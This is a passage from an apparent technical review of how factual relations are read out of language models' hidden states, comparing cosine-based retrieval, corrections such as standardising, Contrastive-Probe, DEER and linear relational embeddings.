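BERT-base's prompts may have done badly partly because Henlein and Mehler used only one token of each longer name for scoring, such as "living" for "living room" and "curtain" for "shower curtain". Their result is therefore weak evidence that cosine is better than a well-designed prompt, even for BERT.

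The neural classifier beat cosine by 0.35 on BERT-base and by 0.51 on GPT-J. Both used vectors from the same sentences, so those vectors contained information about rooms that cosine missed. Henlein and Mehler suggest that the models may store this information in a form that only a sophisticated method can read. But a linear classifier scored 0.73 on BERT-base and 0.66 on GPT-J, so much of the information seems fairly accessible.

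As with static vectors, the labelled examples gave the classifiers information about the relation that cosine similarity lacked. Henlein and Mehler also tuned the neural classifier's settings, so its scores may be somewhat too high even though the test objects were unseen.

The five-neighbour classifier is also a form of nearest-neighbour search. It finds the five objects closest to the fridge and predicts the fridge's room by a vote over their known rooms. It beat cosine, which compares the fridge with the kitchen directly, in all five models. The labels must have helped, but cosine may also have done worse because objects and rooms are different kinds of thing. If so, a search for Vienna that starts from Austria would have the same problem, because countries and cities also differ in kind.

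A strong association between two things also did not establish how they were related. When Henlein and Mehler hid the relation word, BERT-large correctly predicted "in" for objects and rooms, but mostly predicted "used by" for parts and the objects they belong to.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

Cosine similarity works best when vectors point in many directions, but Ethayarajh found that a transformer's hidden states occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the hidden states of two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

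A high average cosine is harmless if every cosine rises by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same, but a large shared component can also change the ranking. In this invented example, all the vectors have 10 in the first dimension and differ only in the other two.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with Austria (10, 1, 0) | Cosine after removing the shared 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | (10, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 1.000 |
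| Graz | (10, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.998 | 0.707 |
| Banana | (10, −1, 0) | 0.980 | −1.000 |

Without the shared component, Vienna points in the same direction as Austria, and "banana" points in the opposite direction. Adding the shared component makes Graz the nearest neighbour of Austria and leaves Vienna only slightly closer than "banana". When the shared part is this large, cosine depends mostly on the distance between the small parts that differ. Vienna ranks below Graz because its value of 3 is far from Austria's 1, even though both have the same sign.

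### A few dimensions that dominate the score

Cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens, and found that between one and five dimensions often dominate. In layer 11 of BERT-base, a single dimension out of 768 supplied 88% of the average cosine. When they removed it and recalculated the cosines, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so different pairs now looked similar. In word2vec, the cosines recalculated without the top dimension still explained 99.8% of the variance, and BERT's input layer was just as stable.

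Suppose the vectors for Austria, Vienna and Graz are (2, 1, 10), (2, 1, 2) and (1, −2, 10). On the first two dimensions alone, Austria has a cosine of 1 with Vienna and 0 with Graz. On all three, it has a cosine of 0.81 with Vienna and 0.95 with Graz, because Austria and Graz share a large value in the third dimension.

The dominant dimensions would be less of a problem if the model relied on them as heavily as cosine similarity does. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting individual dimensions to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing the dominant dimensions in the last layer hardly affected the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, another transformer, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the input, so cosine similarity can depend heavily on features that have little to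 do with a word's meaning.

### Hubs that are close to almost everything

Some vectors, called *hubs*, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Hubs can arise when vectors share a common component. For example, if three countries have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), any two of them have a cosine of 0.5. A token with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with each country, so it is the nearest neighbour of all three, even though it shares only the common component with them.

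Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five left-to-right models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They defined a hub as an item among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared the vectors the models use to score output tokens, the top hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and "madeupword0000" in OPT. Scaling all vectors to the same length, which gives the same ranking as cosine, removed the problem in only one model. Hidden states for whole passages also had hubs, which were close to passages with unrelated meanings.

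Restricting the candidates to cities keeps out junk tokens, but a city whose vector lies near the average of the candidates' vectors could still be the nearest neighbour for many countries.

Prompted queries are less vulnerable to meaningless hubs. Such hubs commonly arise when all distances become nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen when a model compares its hidden state with the output tokens, unless the output probabilities also become nearly equal. They did find hubs among the predictions, but these were frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

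Training adjusts hidden states to work well in this comparison with output tokens, but it doesn't directly reward a high cosine similarity between the hidden states of "Austria" and "Vienna". A model can therefore answer a prompt about Austria's capital correctly even if the two names are not neighbours.

### Corrections and their measured effect

The simplest correction is *centring*, which subtracts the average vector μ from every vector. *Standardising* also divides each dimension by its standard deviation σ:

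$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The example with the dominant third dimension shows why the division can matter. Suppose this dimension has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4 across the vocabulary, while the other two each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Cosine with Austria | Raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.81 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| Graz | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

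Centring alone leaves the third dimension with the largest values, and Vienna falls even further behind. Standardising puts Vienna first.

*Whitening* goes further by also removing correlations between dimensions. A related method, all-but-the-top, centres the vectors and deletes the few directions in which they vary most. Another option is to replace the numbers in each vector with their ranks and correlate those, which limits the influence of any extreme value.

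Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections, all except whitening, on human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best overall and improved the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation also helped, though often by less. Centring helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated. All-but-the-top did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After a suitable correction, the upper layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, so their apparent decline was largely due to the uncorrected measure.

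These results suggest that standardising might improve Dufter and colleagues' scores for BERT's upper layers. It might do little for the first two layers, which scored best on LAMA but are in the part of BERT where standardising helped least. Ratings of ordinary words are also only an indirect guide to retrieving facts about entities.

Averaging over sentences addresses the separate problem of variation between contexts, so experimenters can combine it with these corrections. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) normalises the vector from each sentence and then averages. The order makes no difference for centring and standardising as long as μ and σ stay the same, but it matters for ranks, because averaging the ranks can give a different result from ranking the averaged vector.

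To correct for hubs, Nielsen and colleagues recommend methods that penalise candidates for being close to everything. One of these, cross-domain similarity local scaling, lowers a candidate's score when its average similarity to its nearest neighbours is high. All these corrections leave the model unchanged, whereas contrastive retraining changes the space so that matching texts lie close together.

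### Large generative models

Newer models differ widely in how similar their hidden states are to one another. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the hidden states of the last tokens. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Excluding the last layer, the average stayed roughly constant across layers, whereas Ethayarajh found a steep rise in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.6 would be well above average in Llama and below average in Pythia, so raw cosines from different models are not comparable.

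A neighbour search for facts also depends on whether cosine tracks relatedness or similarity in kind. Paris is related to France but more similar in kind to Rome. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave the model examples that paired definitions with words, followed by a new definition and an arrow. They used the hidden state at the arrow in the second-to-last layer as the vector for the defined concept.

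They compared these vectors, made with 48 worked examples, with human ratings from two collections. SimLex-999 rates similarity in kind and MTurk-771 rates relatedness.

| Vectors | Similarity in kind | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3, rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| fastText, better of the two measures | 0.464 | 0.753 |

Cosine between Llama's vectors has a substantial correlation with relatedness (0.668), so Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that it captures similarity instead of relatedness. The two collections also contain different word pairs, so the 0.037 difference between their correlations means little.

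fastText is much better at capturing relatedness than similarity in kind, which may help explain why it does well at matching countries with cities. Llama's plain cosines track relatedness less closely than fastText's, but using rank correlation instead closes the gap. A fact-retrieval test that used only cosine might therefore make Llama's vectors look worse than they are.

Xu and colleagues' vectors come from definitions of ordinary words, so they do not show how well a search among named entities would work. The vectors also depend on the text before the definition. With one worked example, the pattern of similarities between concepts correlated at 0.800 with the pattern from 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.970 with 24 examples. Two experimenters could therefore get different neighbours from the same model and definitions. Since the method needs hidden states, outsiders can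 apply it only to models whose weights are available.

A good neighbour score shows that a simple rule can recover the association from the model's vectors, but a poor score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Dufter and colleagues used bare names and uncorrected cosine, either of which could have hidden associations that BERT had learned. Repeating their search with standardised vectors averaged over real sentences would be a fairer test. Even if that score were low, a prompt, or a map trained to predict answers from hidden states, might still recover the facts.

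## Retrieval with the relation written into the query

Relation-aware retrieval changes one term in the formula for relation-blind retrieval. Instead of the subject's own vector, the query is a vector $q_r(s)$ that the model computes from a text naming both the subject and the relation, such as "The capital of Austria is ...":

$$\hat{o}_r(s)=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \cos(q_r(s),e_c)$$

Cosine similarity still determines the ranking, but the query vector now depends on the relation r. Austria can therefore have one nearest neighbour when the query text specifies its capital and another when it specifies its second-largest city, so the ceiling of 1/m no longer applies.

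The comparison between fastText and BERT changed both whether the query named the relation and how the answer was read out. Relation-aware retrieval names the relation in the query, as the BERT method did, but finds the answer by nearest-neighbour search, as the fastText method did.

| Method | Relation in the query | Answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-blind retrieval | no | cosine |
| Relation-aware retrieval | yes | cosine |
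| Prompted query | yes | output probabilities |

The margin between a prompted query and relation-blind retrieval therefore splits into two parts:

$$P_{\text{prompted}}-P_{\text{blind}}=(P_{\text{aware}}-P_{\text{blind}})+(P_{\text{prompted}}-P_{\text{aware}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of naming the relation, and the second is the effect of reading the answer from probabilities instead of cosines. If the prompted, blind and aware scores were 50%, 20% and 35%, each effect would be 15 percentage points. The split isolates the two effects only when all three scores come from the same model and the same candidates.

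A query is a sentence and a candidate is a name, so a model may give them very different vectors even when the name answers the query. One solution is to retrain the model briefly so that queries and their answers have similar vectors. Another is to word both texts so that their vectors are comparable without retraining.

### Contrastive-Probe

*Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) retrains biomedical models before testing them, in a field full of long names. Its test set, MedLAMA, draws on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a database that merges more than 150 medical vocabularies and holds over 35 million triples. MedLAMA covers 19 of the database's 818 relation types, such as "may prevent" and "gene encodes gene product", with 1,000 sampled queries for each. A query has 2.3 correct answers on average and at most ten. Only 2.6% of the answers are single tokens, compared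 with all of them in LAMA.

Their method, Contrastive-Probe, works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 random sentences from PubMed, a collection of biomedical texts, and replace the second half of each with a blank. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely ..." and the answer "reduces coronavirus infections".
2. Train the model to give each query a vector close to its own answer's and far from those of other sentences.
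3. Feed the retrained model a medical query, such as "Elvitegravir may prevent ...", and return the entities whose vectors are nearest.

For a text a whose other half is b, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{w(a,b)}{\sum_{t\in B}w(a,t)},\qquad w(a,t)=e^{\cos(f(a),\,f(t))/\tau}$$

where B is the set of queries and answers in the same training batch, and w is the weight that a text gets for being close to a. The vector f(t) is the hidden state of a marker that BERT puts at the start of every input, so a name has one vector however many tokens it contains. The constant τ is 0.03, which makes the objective very sensitive to small differences. A text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 28 times its weight. Training takes 200 steps and less than a minute on two graphics cards.

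In the results below, any of a query's correct answers counts as right.

| Method | Model | Precision at one | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | SciFive-large | 0.55% | 2.03% |
| Averaging log probabilities over blanks | BERT | 0.06% | 0.73% |
| Averaging log probabilities over blanks | BlueBERT | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| Averaging log probabilities over blanks | BioBERT | 0.28% | 3.03% |
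| Contrastive-Probe | BERT | 1.95% | 6.96% |
| Contrastive-Probe | BlueBERT | 4.87% | 19.87% |
| Contrastive-Probe | BioBERT | 3.28% | 15.46% |
| Contrastive-Probe | PubMedBERT | 5.71% | 24.31% |

The jump from about 3% to 24.31% comes from both a better method and a different model. Meng and colleagues could not test PubMedBERT with the older methods because the part that turns its hidden states into token probabilities is not public. Comparing the methods on the same model is fairer, and the gain is still large, with BioBERT's Hit@10 rising from 3.03% to 15.46%.

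Some medical queries share words with their answers, such as a query asking what magnesium chloride may prevent, where the answer is magnesium deficiency. Meng and colleagues removed such queries to make a hard set. On this set, PubMedBERT's Hit@10 fell only to 21.74%, while general-purpose BERT's fell from 6.96% to 3.27%. Overlapping words therefore seem to account for much of BERT's small score but little of PubMedBERT's.

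Filling in the blank did at least as well as Contrastive-Probe on single-token answers, especially outside medicine. Meng and colleagues expected this, because masked models learn by filling in single tokens. As answers got longer, Contrastive-Probe became more accurate, while filling in blanks became less accurate.

But long answers do not guarantee a gain. Only 2.2% of the answers in BioLAMA, a similar test set released by another group at about the same time, are single tokens. Meng and colleagues report six comparisons in which both methods used the same model on the same part of BioLAMA, and in five of them filling in blanks put a correct answer in the top five more often. On the part drawn from Wikidata, for example, the model Bio-LM scored 25.92% with blanks and 18.74% with Contrastive-Probe. The large gains on MedLAMA may therefore depend on the test set or on how well the blank-filling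 method handles names of several tokens.

To see where in the network the facts become readable, Meng and colleagues removed the upper layers and applied the method to the rest. Removing the last layer lowered accuracy only slightly, but removing the last three lowered it sharply. The exception was the relation "associated morphology of", on which PubMedBERT scored over 15% with just its first three layers, more than with the full network. The paper's example of this relation links "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" to "traumatic arteriovenous fistula", so the lower layers may simply be matching similar names.

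The automatic scores may also be too low, because UMLS is incomplete. Meng and colleagues asked an expert with a doctorate in cell biology to rate PubMedBERT's ten best answers to each of 15 queries. UMLS contained 13 of these 150 answers, while 33 counted as correct under the expert's ratings. The resulting 22% is a share of answers, not queries, so it is not comparable with the 24.31% above. One expert and 15 queries are too few to estimate how much UMLS misses.

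### Searching among all entities

In the MedLAMA tests, Contrastive-Probe ranked entities of every kind. For the query "Elvitegravir may prevent ...", the candidates included genes, cells and drugs as well as diseases. Dufter and colleagues' candidate lists held only objects of the relation being queried. Meng and colleagues report that earlier candidate-ranking methods "decay drastically" when the candidates include all entities, but they do not give the scores for the restricted lists.

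In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) measured a similar effect in a multilingual BERT. They translated LAMA into 53 languages and compared restricting the candidates to the relation's own objects with allowing everything the model could write. For multi-token answers, precision at one averaged 17% with the restriction and 3% without it.

Without the restriction, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to whether it knows the fact. Multilingual BERT completed "... was born in ..." with years, which fit the sentence but not the question. Grammar can also rule out the right answer. French uses a different word for "in" before each of Cyprus, Mexico and India, so no single template suits all three. Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct and reword the German, Hindi and Japanese templates, but the scores hardly improved. In German, the largest change was from 18.1%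 to 20.9%.

An unrestricted candidate set should hurt retrieval most when the query omits the relation, since only a query that names the relation can indicate the type of answer. Contrastive-Probe's score on MedLAMA therefore depends on finding the right type of answer as well as ranking answers within that type, and is not directly comparable with scores from candidate lists that contain only the right type.

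### Does retraining change what the model knows?

Contrastive-Probe trains the model before testing it, so it arguably measures a different model from the one the experimenter started with. The training could add facts, erase them or teach the model a new way of guessing.

The possibility that the brief training added facts to the models is the least serious of these concerns. The 10,000 sentences are random, and Meng and colleagues got similar results with sentences from Wikipedia. Across ten samples of sentences, PubMedBERT's Hit@10 had a standard deviation of only 1.29 points. BlueBERT also scored far higher than BioBERT after the same training, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge came from the sentences. These results support Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge was already in the original parameters.

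It is harder to rule out that Contrastive-Probe's training erases facts. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) trained BERT for other tasks and then tested it on LAMA. Every version had lost some facts. A version trained to rank search results lost 35%, and one trained to answer questions lost 53%. Both also gained some facts that the original had missed. Ranking is the closer parallel to Contrastive-Probe, but Contrastive-Probe trains for only 200 steps on random sentences, which changes the model much less than training for a full task, so its losses are probably smaller.

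Training may also teach the model new ways to guess, which is a more serious problem when testing whether it knows relations. The two halves of a sentence usually share a topic, so a model can often match them by topic alone. It may therefore learn to place "Elvitegravir may prevent ..." near anything associated with the drug, whether or not the drug prevents it. Training on random sentences does not rule this out, because nearly all sentences stick to one topic.

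Accuracy also depends on the length of training. It peaked after different numbers of steps for different relations, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the best number varies between models too. They trained every model for 200 steps, so a model could rank lower just because it needed more or less training.

### DEER and the one-word prompt

*Cosine Similarity as Logits?* (Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents DEER, a method for left-to-right models that requires no retraining. DEER builds on PromptEOL, which produces a vector for a whole sentence.

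*Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptEOL, which puts a sentence into a template ending with "means in one word:" and an opening quotation mark, then takes the hidden state at the end. The model normally uses this vector to predict its next token, and the template makes a one-word summary of the sentence a more likely next token. For "A jockey riding a horse", the vector was closest to the model's vector for "equestrian". Without "in one word", it was closest to "The", which is a likely start to a longer explanation but gives no information about the sentence.

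DEER uses two templates. The query template lists eight random triples as examples and ends with an unfinished one, such as "(deer, hypernym,", where a hypernym is a broader term. The candidate template gives an entity's name and a short description, then prompts the model for the name's meaning in one word. DEER takes the last hidden state for each prompt. If the model has learned the fact, the word it is about to produce after the query should be similar in meaning to the word that sums up the correct candidate, so the two hidden states should have a high cosine similarity.

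The eight examples in the query can involve different relations, so they show the model the format of a triple but do not identify the relation being queried. Wu and colleagues' lists of pairs do identify it, but here the model has to get the relation from its name.

The main practical gain is speed. BEAR's rule scores every completed sentence, so it needs one text for each combination of query and candidate. DEER processes each query and each candidate once, and comparing the vectors afterwards takes little time. For Q queries and E candidates, the numbers of texts are

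$$\text{BEAR: } Q\times E\qquad\qquad\text{DEER: } Q+E$$

Jinno and colleagues compared the two on WN18RR, a set of relations between word meanings from the dictionary database WordNet. With 93,003 queries and 40,943 candidates, BEAR's rule needs about 3.8 billion texts and DEER about 134,000. DEER finished in 16 minutes with the smallest GPT-2 on one graphics card. Jinno and colleagues timed BEAR's rule on up to 151 queries and estimated 330 days for the full set. Their fitted rate of 274 seconds per query would give about 295 days, so the estimate is rough, but DEER is far faster by either figure.

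The saving matters much less on BEAR's data, where most relations have at most 25 candidates. It matters most in searches over all the entities in a database, where restricted lists no longer help limit candidates to the right type.

### Cosines against probabilities on the same query

To check that DEER measures knowledge, Jinno and colleagues compared it with LAMA-style scoring, using the same query vector for both. LAMA-style scoring passed the vector to the model's output layer and ranked the candidates by the probability of their token, while DEER compared the vector with the candidates' vectors. The relation was in the query both times, so this test isolates most of the effect of how the answer is read out.

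The main test used 596 WN18RR queries with single-token answers and 4,948 candidates. The correlation is between the logarithms of the ranks that the two methods assigned to the correct answer.

| Model | Correlation | Precision at one, LAMA-style | Precision at one, DEER | Hit@10, LAMA-style | Hit@10, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.496 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 7% | 2% |
| OPT-350M | 0.496 | 3% | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
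| OPT-1.3B | 0.737 | 6% | 3% | 16% | 14% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.804 | 22% | 9% | 36% | 35% |

For OPT-6.7B, the two methods put the correct answer in the top ten almost equally often, but LAMA-style scoring put it first more than twice as often. This gap is compatible with a correlation of 0.804 because the correlation covers the whole range of ranks, from first place to the thousands. The gap may be because a one-word summary blurs fine distinctions. If the model would sum up several related animals with much the same word, their vectors will be close together and small differences will decide which comes first.

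LAMA-style scoring does not always outperform DEER. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on the same data, its precision at one was 1%, compared with 9% for DEER. On 98 queries from YAGO, a database of facts about entities, OPT-1.3B scored 49% with LAMA-style scoring and 46% with DEER, and the ranks correlated at 0.900. That test had only 90 candidates.

Agreement also stops rising with model size. An earlier version of the study, which Jinno and colleagues presented in March 2025, included a larger model, OPT-30B. Its correlation was 0.763, compared with 0.806 for OPT-6.7B. The one-word prompt may work less well in very large models, since Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that OPT-66B matched human similarity ratings less well than OPT-6.7B. If so, a lower DEER score for a larger model would be weak evidence that it knows less.

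Cosines and probabilities can disagree for a more basic reason. Nielsen and Grivas, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosine between two of a model's output vectors gives no information about the probabilities it assigns. Their proof concerns output vectors, whereas DEER compares hidden states, so it does not rule out DEER. But it does mean agreement between the two scores has to be shown by experiment.

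That agreement was weak on BEAR's own data. Jinno and colleagues compared DEER with BEAR's rule on four randomly chosen relations, using OPT-6.7B. The correlations were 0.361 for languages people use, 0.345 for who produced a work, and 0.150 and 0.090 for the other two. They were calculated from plain ranks among at most 60 candidates, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in the table. The wording of the relation may also partly explain the weak agreement. The paper's plot labels the relation with a correlation of 0.150 "had", which would have given the model almost no information about what was being asked if the query used that label.

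### Why sentence probabilities penalise long answers

Another reason for disagreement is the length of the answer. BEAR's rule adds up log probabilities, which are never above zero, so each further token in a name can only lower the total. The sum correctly measures how likely the model is to write that exact name. But a model may give an answer a high probability across all its names and still give the full official name a low one, because it could also write a shorter name.

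Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. Wiland and colleagues illustrate it with "gift", which is one token, and "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Hardly anything but "ir" can follow "so" and "uven", so the last token has a probability close to 1 and raises the word's average. Their example uses invented probabilities.

| Word | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
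|---|---|---|---|
| gift | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| souvenir | 0.02, 0.60, 0.98 | −4.44 | −1.48 |

"Gift" scores higher than "souvenir" with the sum but lower with the mean. Wiland and colleagues found that the mean tended to give lower accuracy on BEAR, so they recommend the sum.

The same pattern appears in recommender systems that use language models to suggest products. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found that summing token scores favoured products with short titles, while dividing by length shifted the bias towards long ones. To correct this, they measure length by counting each token as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that could have appeared there, so a token with no alternatives counts as zero.

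*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes another correction, which subtracts the score the answer gets without the question:

$$\log P(c\mid\text{question})-\log P(c\mid\text{neutral text})$$

The neutral text can be as short as "Answer:". A long or rare name has a low probability in both terms, which cancels much of the penalty for its length or rarity.

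DEER gives every candidate one vector, whatever its length. To test whether this removes the length bias, Jinno and colleagues took 500 WN18RR queries and correlated the number of tokens in the correct answer with its rank, using OPT-1.3B. The correlation was 0.005 for DEER. For BEAR's rule, the paper reports 0.484 in the text but 0.609 in a figure. The higher number is probably right because it fits the paper's p-value for this test, while 0.484 is close to a different result, the 0.483 correlation between the two methods' ranks. Either way, longer answers ranked clearly worse under BEAR's rule.

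This is good evidence of a length bias only if long answers are no harder than short ones, as Jinno and colleagues assume. Longer names may well belong to rarer concepts, in which case some correlation would be expected even without a bias. Removing the bias also did not make DEER more accurate than BEAR's rule. With OPT-1.3B on these data, DEER put the correct answer in the top ten for 21% of queries, compared with 34% for BEAR's rule. Retrieval can also be affected by length, since Contrastive-Probe did better on longer answers.

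### Descriptions and the missing control

DEER's candidate descriptions let it distinguish entities that share a name, but they can also reveal answers. The description of "deer" in the paper contrasts it with Bovidae, the family that includes cattle. If a query involved Bovidae, the model could connect it with "deer" from the description alone, even if it had learned nothing about deer in training. In the earlier version of the study, Jinno and colleagues left descriptions of the subject out of the query for this reason.

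They argue that the effect is small, because DEER's ranks correlate well with those of LAMA-style scoring, which uses no descriptions. But a high overall correlation does not rule out leaks on particular queries. The YAGO result is better evidence, since that data set has no descriptions and DEER still came within three points of LAMA-style scoring. Testing DEER on WN18RR with and without descriptions would measure the effect directly.

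A larger gap is that neither study reports a clear score for the same method without the relation. Contrastive-Probe scores 24.31% and DEER scores 35%, so a correct answer is often near the query, but it might be almost as near to a query that contained only the subject. Without a score for that subject-only query, the first bracket in the split at the start, $P_{\text{aware}}-P_{\text{blind}}$, remains unknown.

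Jinno and colleagues' appendix appears to contain this control. To test how sensitive DEER is to wording, they tried three deliberately worse templates, which scored between 5.4% and 10.9% Hit@10 on WN18RR. As printed, none of the templates names a relation; each contains only an entity's name and description, followed by a request for one word. If these were the queries, the scores would measure DEER's performance when it is given the subject but not the relation.

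It is not clear that the relation was removed from these queries. The captions call the templates query templates, but they contain a name and a description, like DEER's candidate template, whereas the normal query has no description. The appendix also interprets the results as showing that DEER's "relational reasoning" withstands changes in wording, which would make little sense if the relation had been removed. It doesn't say which model produced the scores, so they can't be compared with a matching score for queries that include the relation.

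A proper control would keep DEER's model, candidates and examples, but delete the relation's name from the query and from each of the eight triples, so that the query ends with "(deer,". For Contrastive-Probe, the equivalent would replace "Elvitegravir may prevent ..." with "Elvitegravir ..." after the same retraining. Both tests need only new query vectors, because the candidates' vectors stay the same.

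## What a subject's hidden state holds before the relation is named

The studies of DEER and Contrastive-Probe lacked a control query that gives the subject but not the relation. Research on how left-to-right models recall facts examines the same question inside the network, by testing how much of the answer a model has already added to the subject's hidden state before the relation is named.

### Two stages of recall

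In the usual account, the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Later layers carry the relevant attribute from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. A readout of the subject's state that does not use the relation depends only on the first stage, while a prompted query depends on both.

Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model answered correctly. In these models, attention passes information between tokens. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt,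 which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers. The end of the prompt therefore seems to take in the relation before it draws on the subject.

Geva and colleagues passed the subject's hidden state through the model's output layer, as if it were the final hidden state, to see what it contained. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The share of top tokens found in the subject's Wikipedia paragraphs rose through the layers to almost 50%. The average of the name's static token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Switching off early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

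This measure counts any word that tends to appear in text about the subject, so it shows association. The right answer is usually not among the top tokens. In cases where GPT-2's attention later extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's own readout was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. That is far better than chance, but a method that returns only the top-ranked token would miss the answer.

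Later work has complicated the account. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe recall as spread over several mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in attention than in the feed-forward layers, unlike GPT-based models. The same two stages may therefore occur across models even when different parts of the network carry them out.

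Whether the subject's hidden state can reflect the relation also depends on word order. In a left-to-right model, the state at "Austria" cannot reflect the relation in "Austria has its capital in ...", because the relation comes later, but it may in "The capital of Austria is ...".

### Replacing the later layers with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could stand in for the second stage. Let **s** be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and **o** the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. With the prompt c fixed, the model computes **o** from **s** by some complicated function F. Near a known subject $s_0$, a straight-line approximation is

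$$F(s,c)\approx F(s_0,c)+J_0\,(s-s_0)$$

where $J_0$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. The researchers computed this approximation for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results:

$$W=\operatorname{mean}_i J_i,\qquad b=\operatorname{mean}_i\left[F(s_i,c_i)-J_i s_i\right]$$

The averaged matrix turned out to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. The result is a *linear relational embedding*:

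$$o\approx\beta Ws+b$$

Each relation has one W and one b. If the approximation is good, the same W and b should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including capitals, company headquarters, past tenses and the colours of fruit. They counted only the examples that GPT-J answered correctly, about half of the 11,089 in the data set. Their main measure, *faithfulness*, is the share of new subjects for which the linear map gives the same first token as the full model. It averaged 59%, compared with 43% without the correction β, and exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The worst case was company chief executives. GPT-J named 69 of them correctly, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers.

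The examples in these prompts show the relation before the subject appears, so the subject's state might already reflect it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also applied their maps to states from prompts that contained only the subject. Faithfulness was similar, which suggests that the subject's state holds the information before anything indicates the relation.

They also checked whether GPT-J uses this information. If the map is right, its inverse gives the change to Miles Davis's state that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

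$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

The edits used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions in W, and they produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe would be.

Linear maps can also recover facts that a prompt fails to bring out. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a false sentence, such as one saying that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. Across 11,891 prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, although it would have been right without the distraction. The linear map, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject, was right 54% of the time. When the prompt told the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the model was right 3% of the time and the map 63%.

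### What the two simplest maps imply for plain similarity

Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with two simpler ones. One passes **s** directly to the output layer, as Geva and colleagues did. This resembles relation-blind retrieval with the whole vocabulary as candidates, except that it compares a hidden state with output vectors and uses a dot product instead of a cosine. The other adds to **s** the average difference between **o** and **s** for the relation, much as the offset method for word analogies adds a fixed vector. Both were much less faithful than the full linear map.

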